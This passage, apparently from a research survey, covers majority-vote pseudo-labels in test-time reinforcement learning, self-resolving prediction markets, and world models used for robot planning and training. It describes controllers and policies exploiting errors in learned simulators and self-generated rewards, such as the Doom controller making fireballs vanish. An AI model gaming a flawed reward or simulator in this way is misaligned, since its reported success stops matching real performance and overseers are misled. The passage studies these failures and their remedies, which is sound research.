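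Collecting more votes doesn't solve this, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a problem has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60 percent of the time. The majority is right with probability 75 percent for 11 votes and 98 percent for 101. If the model is right 40 percent of the time, those figures fall to 25 and 2 percent. More votes make the label more stable, but a large wrong majority looks just like a large right one. Training then makes the winning answer more common, which gives it a larger majority in the next round. *TRUER* (2026) reports that the right answer is often among the samples but loses the vote. Late in one training run it examined, 82 percent of the reward errors were rewards for wrong answers.

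*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this puzzling early success by looking at whole batches of problems. All the problems in a batch change the same network, so errors that push it in unrelated directions largely cancel, while the changes that correct answers have in common add up. In five models, the average update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the average update from true answers, to within measurement error. In one model's first batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority, yet the combined update still favored the right answer on 82 percent of them.

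The effect of errors depends on whether they have something in common. When Wilson and colleagues reversed 20 percent of the true labels at random, the average update kept its direction. When they reversed the same share by a rule based on the length of the answer, the cosine between the new direction and the correct one fell from about 1 to 0.29. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.) When the rule reversed 31 percent of the labels, the cosine was slightly negative, so the update pointed away from the correct direction.

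The collapse in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment fits this account, because giving one stock answer to every problem is an error that all the problems share. However, Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, and for only 20 steps. Even in that time, training on true answers raised majority accuracy on 500 test problems from 74.7 to 84.5 percent, while training on votes raised it to 77.2 percent.

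Results from longer runs are less encouraging. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards that models compute from their own outputs, including majority votes and measures of confidence. With every reward, performance rose and then fell, and the timing depended mainly on how good the model was at the start. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only a model specialized in mathematics stayed stable under prolonged training on majority votes.

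Shafayat and colleagues could avoid the collapse by stopping training early, and they chose when to stop by testing the model on a labeled 1 percent of the problems. They also tried taking all the votes from a frozen copy of the original model. This kept training stable, much as a slowly updated copy of the model does in Q-learning, and reached about the same performance. But a frozen copy's mistakes are never corrected, and Wilson and colleagues found that frozen votes pushed training in the right direction much more weakly than votes from the current model.

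A check from outside the model can correct a wrong majority. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives more weight in the vote to answers that a software tool has verified. He, Zuo and colleagues also had a model check its answers on tasks where checking is easier than solving, and the model kept improving without the usual collapse. They call that evidence preliminary.

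### Markets that settle on their own last forecast

Some questions never get an outcome that could settle a prediction market, such as how many jobs a policy created compared with what would have happened without it. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) propose paying traders according to the market's own final forecast.

Traders arrive one at a time, each with some private information. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and makes one of their own, after which the market closes with a small fixed probability. If a trader moves the forecast from q₀ to q and the final forecast is r, the trader receives

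r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

This is the logarithmic score with r in place of the outcome. If a trader honestly reports 60 percent and later traders believe it, the trader expects the final forecast to average 60 percent too, because the trader expects the upward and downward effects of new information to cancel out on average.

But the trader can also influence the final forecast. Suppose the market stands at 50 percent, a trader believes 60, and the last trader has no information and copies the previous report. Reporting 60 percent honestly would earn the trader about 0.02, while claiming 90 percent would earn about 0.37, because the score is higher when both forecasts agree on a probability near certainty. The same incentive led the newspaper's forecaster to announce a bank run, but here the trader only has to influence another forecast.

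Srinivasan and colleagues remove this incentive by putting enough traders between each scored report and the final forecast used to score it. The last k traders receive a flat fee. Everyone else is scored against the final forecast, which includes at least k pieces of information that arrived after their report. The influence of any one report shrinks exponentially as k grows. If each trader's private signal is right 70 percent of the time, then by their formula a false report can shift the expected final forecast by at most one percentage point when k = 45. Traders don't know when the market will close, so they can't count on being last.

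They prove that when k is large enough, each trader does best by telling the truth if everyone else does. The proof assumes that traders are perfectly rational, care only about their expected payment, and have the same beliefs before receiving their private signals. The signals must also be independent of one another given the true answer, and none can be almost worthless or almost decisive.

Some of these assumptions would often fail. *Carroll Mechanisms* points out that the traders must not care about the answer and that their forecasts must not affect it, which rules out many of the decisions people would want such a market for. It also argues that truth-telling fails when two groups start from different beliefs. If the last trader belongs to one group, the other group gets paid according to beliefs it rejects, so its members have a reason to report something other than what they believe.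 If people can trade anonymously, one person could make many of the last k trades, which would then contain far less independent information than the proof requires.

Under the proof's assumptions, patterns other than truth-telling are also stable. Everyone could repeat the same forecast, although that would earn them nothing. They could also all swap the meanings of "yes" and "no". Srinivasan and colleagues consider these patterns less plausible, but the payments alone don't rule them out, because no payment depends on the true answer.

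*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more skeptical, and compares the asset in such a market to a bubble with no fundamental value. It describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The organizers settled it at its final prices because the replications were taking too long. The forecasts turned out to be right 75 percent of the time, but this isn't evidence that a self-resolving market works, because the traders had expected the real results to settle their bets.

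Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that an organizer with k trusted forecasters could put them last in the market. Earlier traders would then have to predict what informed, honest people will conclude, and the market would depend on those people having good evidence of their own.

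## World models used for planning and training

A world model is a network that learns to predict what happens next, given a situation and an action. A robot's world model, for example, might take a camera image and an arm movement and predict the next image. The training target is the observation that actually followed, so a world model doesn't have to learn from estimates, whereas the critics and markets in the previous section partly did. Because a prediction can't change recorded data, world models look like the best case for the claim that training an estimate for accuracy protects it from manipulation.

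Developers use world models in three ways. A planner runs many possible action sequences through the model and carries out the one with the best predicted result. A policy can practice inside the model, which is cheaper and safer than practicing on a real robot. Developers can also test a finished policy there. Each use relies on rollouts, which are chains of predictions where the model predicts one step and then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next.

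A world model learns to predict recordings of past behavior accurately, such as a human operator's actions or random moves. A planner that compares a thousand action sequences will consider many that are unlike the recordings, and it tends to choose ones whose results the model overrates, an effect called the optimizer's curse. A policy trained inside the model also tends to favor overrated actions, and its behavior moves further from the recordings as it learns.

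### Fireballs that never came

The founding example is *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). Ha and Schmidhuber used a scenario from the shooting game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs across a room and the player tries to stay alive for up to 2,100 time steps. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a model on them to predict a compressed version of the next frame and whether the player would die. Then they trained a small controller entirely inside the model.

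In early attempts, the controller found a way of moving that kept the model's monsters from firing in some games. If a fireball started to form, the controller could move in a way that made it vanish, which doesn't work in the real game. The model had learned from random play, which gave it little information about what happens when a player moves like that. The controller could also read the model's internal state, which made the model's mistakes easier to find. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the controller as optimizing against the quirks of a neural network.

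Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to add randomness to the simulation. Their model gives a probability distribution over what comes next, and a setting called the temperature controls how widely the simulation samples from it. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
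| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores about 210 in the real game, and an average above 750 counts as solving it. At the lowest temperature, the controller survived for almost the whole game in the model but did no better than random play in the real game, so choosing by simulated score alone would have selected the controller that actually performed worst.

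At a temperature of 0.10, the simulation hardly ever departed from the likeliest continuation, so the monsters never fired whatever the controller did. The controller had nothing to learn, so this result isn't really exploitation. Higher temperatures brought the fireballs back and made tricks unreliable. For example, a trick that needs the model to make the same kind of mistake 20 times in a row works 82 percent of the time if each mistake has a 99 percent chance, but only 12 percent of the time if added randomness lowers that chance to 90 percent. Too much randomness makes the simulated game too hard to learn from, and scores from the real game were needed to show that a temperature of 1.15 was about right.

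### How small errors grow

Even without a policy looking for mistakes, a long rollout can go badly wrong. Suppose the model adds an error of at most ε at every step, and the system multiplies any existing error by at most L. After H steps the error is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1).

Suppose the model misplaces an object by up to 1 millimeter per step, and each step multiplies the existing error by at most L. If L is 1.1, the error can reach 16 millimeters after 10 steps and more than a meter after 50. If L is 0.9, it never exceeds 10 millimeters. One-step accuracy that is sufficient for one system can therefore be too low for another.

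The formula optimistically assumes that ε stays constant. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *WoVR* that a video model used to train robots predicts new frames from its own slightly wrong ones, while the policy chooses actions further and further from the training data. Both make the next error larger. In their model, a standard measure of visual difference from the real recording nearly doubled, from 0.047 to 0.091, when the rollout grew from 128 to 512 frames.

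One remedy is to keep rollouts short. MBPO, a method that Michael Janner and colleagues published in 2019, starts each rollout from a situation in the real data and runs the model for only a few steps. With L at 1.1, a five-step rollout is off by at most 6 millimeters. On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO needed about 300,000 real steps to match what a standard method without a model achieved in 3 million. But a short rollout doesn't cover what happens later, so the policy has to rely on a bootstrapped value estimate for the rest.

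Jiang and colleagues start some rollouts from recorded moments just before the robot tends to fail, so that the model doesn't first have to simulate everything leading up to them. This raised average success on two sets of simulated tasks slightly, from 79.7 to 82.5 percent.

Another remedy is to train several models and penalize plans on which they disagree. Suppose five models predict that a familiar plan will earn 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 points, and an unfamiliar one 2, 8, 14, 20 and 26. The unfamiliar plan has the higher average, 14 against 10. If the planner subtracts one standard deviation from each average, the familiar plan scores higher, 9.4 against 5.5. MOPO, a 2020 method for learning from fixed recordings, subtracts a penalty of this kind from the reward. It far outscored MBPO on a task where a robot had to run at an angle the recordings didn't show.

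A penalty works only if the models disagree where they are wrong. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, tested this with a single model trained on 200 simulated tasks. They had the model predict the same step several times with different random noise and measured how much the predictions varied. Rollouts with more variation were less accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 in absolute value, and errors were concentrated where training data was sparse. The variation is therefore a useful signal, but it misses any error that all the predictions share.

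### Objective mismatch

A world model's training score counts every error in predicting the next observation, including errors that don't matter to the decision. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Voelcker, Liao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a driving program, which has to predict whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road but not what the clouds will look like. Researchers call this gap between what the model learns and what the agent needs objective mismatch.

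Suppose one model misplaces the pedestrian by 1 unit and gets the clouds exactly right, while another misplaces the pedestrian by 0.1 and gets the clouds wrong by 2. Their squared errors are 1 and 4.01, so the first model has the lower loss in ordinary training. Voelcker and colleagues weight each error by how much the estimated value of the situation changes per unit of that error. If the pedestrian's position changes the value by 10 per unit and the clouds don't affect it, the weighted squared errors are 100 and 1, and the second model has the lower loss.

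As Voelcker and colleagues made the model smaller, control of a simulated hopping robot quickly got worse under ordinary training but stayed stable with the weighted loss. The weighting made little difference on most tasks where the model was large enough and the observations contained little irrelevant information. But the weights come from a learned value estimate, so errors in that estimate affect what the model learns to predict. Demski wanted the predictive layer isolated from reward, and the weighting partly reconnects them.

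In one of Hansen and Wang's experiments, a world model's predictions became more accurate but planning with it got worse. They further trained the model on ten unfamiliar tasks, using 50 recordings of each in which the robot did nothing. The model's rollouts went from much less accurate than repeating the last frame to slightly more accurate. But the score of a planner using the model fell from 0.28 to 0.16, not far above the 0.12 that random actions scored. The recordings showed what the new scenes looked like but not what any action would do.

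Recordings of expert behavior raised the planner's score to 0.36. Recordings of people playing freely led to clearly better video predictions than the expert recordings, but the same planning score. Each score comes from only three attempts per task, so small differences mean little, but the harm from the empty recordings was fairly large.

### Training a policy on simulated experience

World models have improved a lot since 2018. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play of Minecraft. Its policy first imitated the recordings, then practiced only inside the learned world model. In 1,000 one-hour games in the real Minecraft, it made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent and found a diamond in 0.7 percent. An agent that started from a pretrained vision-language model and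 only imitated the recordings made the pickaxe in 11 percent. Experienced players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to get a diamond, so practice in a learned model can help even with tasks this long.

Several parts of the design protect against the problems above. Simulated practice starts from recorded situations, and a KL penalty discourages the policy from departing from a frozen copy of the imitating policy, much as in RLHF. Hafner and colleagues also train the model's predictions on evenly sampled recordings instead of favoring successful ones, to avoid optimistic predictions. During rollouts they add a little noise to earlier frames, which makes the model less sensitive to its own small errors.

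Optimism is a particular problem in world models for robots, because most robot recordings show successful demonstrations. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a model that showed a robot cleanly lifting a milk carton when the real attempt had failed. *VLAW* (2026) attributes this optimism to the same imbalance in the data and adds recordings of the policy's real attempts, including failures.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, explain why a model can fit its data perfectly and still ignore the action. Suppose the recordings contain only one action π(x) for each situation x. Any predictor f(x, a) that uses the action then has exactly the same loss as the predictor

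h(x) = f(x, π(x)),

which uses only the situation. Real models may still learn something about actions from related situations, but nothing in such data requires it.

To repair this, Xu and colleagues altered successful demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip, ran the altered versions and trained the model on the results. On the main set of simulated tasks, the share of failing attempts that the model rated as successes fell from about 80 percent to between 30 and 43 percent in four training runs. One of the repaired models also ranked a successful attempt above a failed one 74 percent of the time, up from about 50, so the improvement didn't come only from rating more attempts as failures. On another set of tasks, however, the model rated only 2.5 percent of failures as successes because it rated almost everything as a failure.

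Better prediction didn't always improve control. In one test, training on altered grasps made the model slightly better at detecting failures, but the robot then opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28.

### Simulated and real success

Testing policies in a world model can work well despite these errors. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) compared a simulator built on the video model Veo with more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked eight policies accurately but predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. The test episodes lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. In other simulators, predicted and real success were also closely correlated across policies, at 0.88 in *PlayWorld* (2026) and 0.98 in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), which compared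 six policies.

Predicted success rates can correlate highly with actual ones and still be wrong. In *DreamTrue* (2026), a baseline model's predicted rates were off by 13 percentage points on average. It overestimated weak policies most clearly, showing their failed grasps as completed. Training on altered actions cut the average error to 7 points. A simulator can also predict the right rate for the wrong reasons, so *WorldFailBench* (2026) checks whether policies fail in the same way and under the same conditions in the model as in the reference environment.

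These tests mostly measure the model on policies that could not adapt to it. Training a policy inside the model is a harder test because the policy can adapt. Jiang and colleagues found that a policy's success rate in the model could keep rising while its success rate in the actual environment lagged behind. They then recorded the improved policy in the environment and retrained the model on those recordings, which brought the two rates closer together.

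New recordings of the improved policy helped more than new recordings of the original policy. On two sets of tasks, a policy trained in a world model based on 1,500 recordings of the original policy succeeded 75.8 percent of the time. Adding 1,000 more recordings of the original policy raised the success rate to 77.5 percent, while adding 1,000 recordings of the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5 percent.

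The gains carried over to real robots. Jiang and colleagues' full method raised average success on three tasks from 51 to 80 percent on one robot arm and from 16 to 29 percent on a less precise one. In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) also alternated between improving the policy and retraining the world model. Two rounds raised real-world success by 37 percentage points on one task and 27 on another, even though their model had predicted the wrong outcome in roughly one test in nine.

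### When the predictor also acts

In the examples so far, one network predicts and another acts. A language model does both, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* notes. It learns to predict text and acts by writing what it predicts would come next. Some robot systems also combine the two roles. *GreenWAM* (2026) reviewed 20 failures of such a system in familiar scenes and found that in 19 of them the system had correctly predicted the bad result of its own action, such as a block that the gripper never released, but acted anyway. An accurate prediction doesn't improve an action unless the system uses the prediction to choose what to do.

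*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) identifies two subtler problems, which arise even if the model predicts its training data perfectly. In the first example, an expert trader with private information about a stock buys before it rises and sells before it falls, always making a profit. A model that sees only the trades and their results correctly learns that profit follows every trade. When the model trades for itself, it lacks the private information, so it buys or sells at random. It still predicts a profit every time but makes one only half the time.

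The model treats its own action as evidence about a hidden fact, as if the action had been chosen by an expert who knew that fact. Pedro Ortega and colleagues named this error an auto-suggestive delusion in 2021. A language model may make the same error when it guesses that someone called Maxwell wrote a paper and then treats the name in its own text as evidence that Maxwell wrote it. More recordings of experts wouldn't help, because the model already draws the right conclusions from experts' actions.

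Douglas and colleagues reproduced the delusion using a small network and a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The correct setting of the first ten was always the same, but the last five changed from game to game, and only the experts in the training data knew them. The trained network greatly overestimated the probability that its own guesses had opened the lock. After further training on its own attempts, with the failures labeled as failures, the measured delusion fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The network barely improved at opening the lock, since it still lacked the code, but it predicted the results of its own attempts much more accurately.

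The second problem is a conflict between the model's current choice and its prediction of its later choices. Suppose a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round gives a 50 percent chance of winning regardless of the later picks, and everything else loses. If the training data comes from players who choose at random, those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because they usually pick a heart later. As a result, only a third of the winners started with a diamond.

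Developers turn the model into a player by having it predict a winner's moves. This player starts with a diamond a third of the time, although it would always follow a first diamond with two more and win. Overall, it wins two thirds of its games. Its first move reflects mistakes that the random players make later in the game but that it wouldn't make itself. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence, and it makes the player too cautious about plans that need several good moves in a row.

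Training the model on its own winning games corrects this. When the model started with a diamond, it always won, so half of its winning games started with one. A model trained on those games starts with a diamond half the time and wins three quarters of its games. Each further round of retraining doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, from even to 2 to 1, then 4 to 1. Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining converges to an optimal policy if the original players had some chance of taking every action in every situation.

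Their tic-tac-toe experiment only partly supported the theorem. Against a random opponent, a model asked to play like a winner scored 0.71 when it moved first, counting a draw as half a win, and 0.83 after two rounds of training on its own games. But the measured incoherence fell in the first round and rose again in the second. The rise doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees coherence only in the limit.

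In both cases the correction came from real results. If the padlock network had been trained on its own predictions of success instead, its mistaken confidence would have persisted. But each round of training on winning games also selects the network's outputs for what they achieve, so the network is no longer trained only for accuracy. Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might sometimes deliberately leave both faults in place to limit how well a powerful predictor can act.
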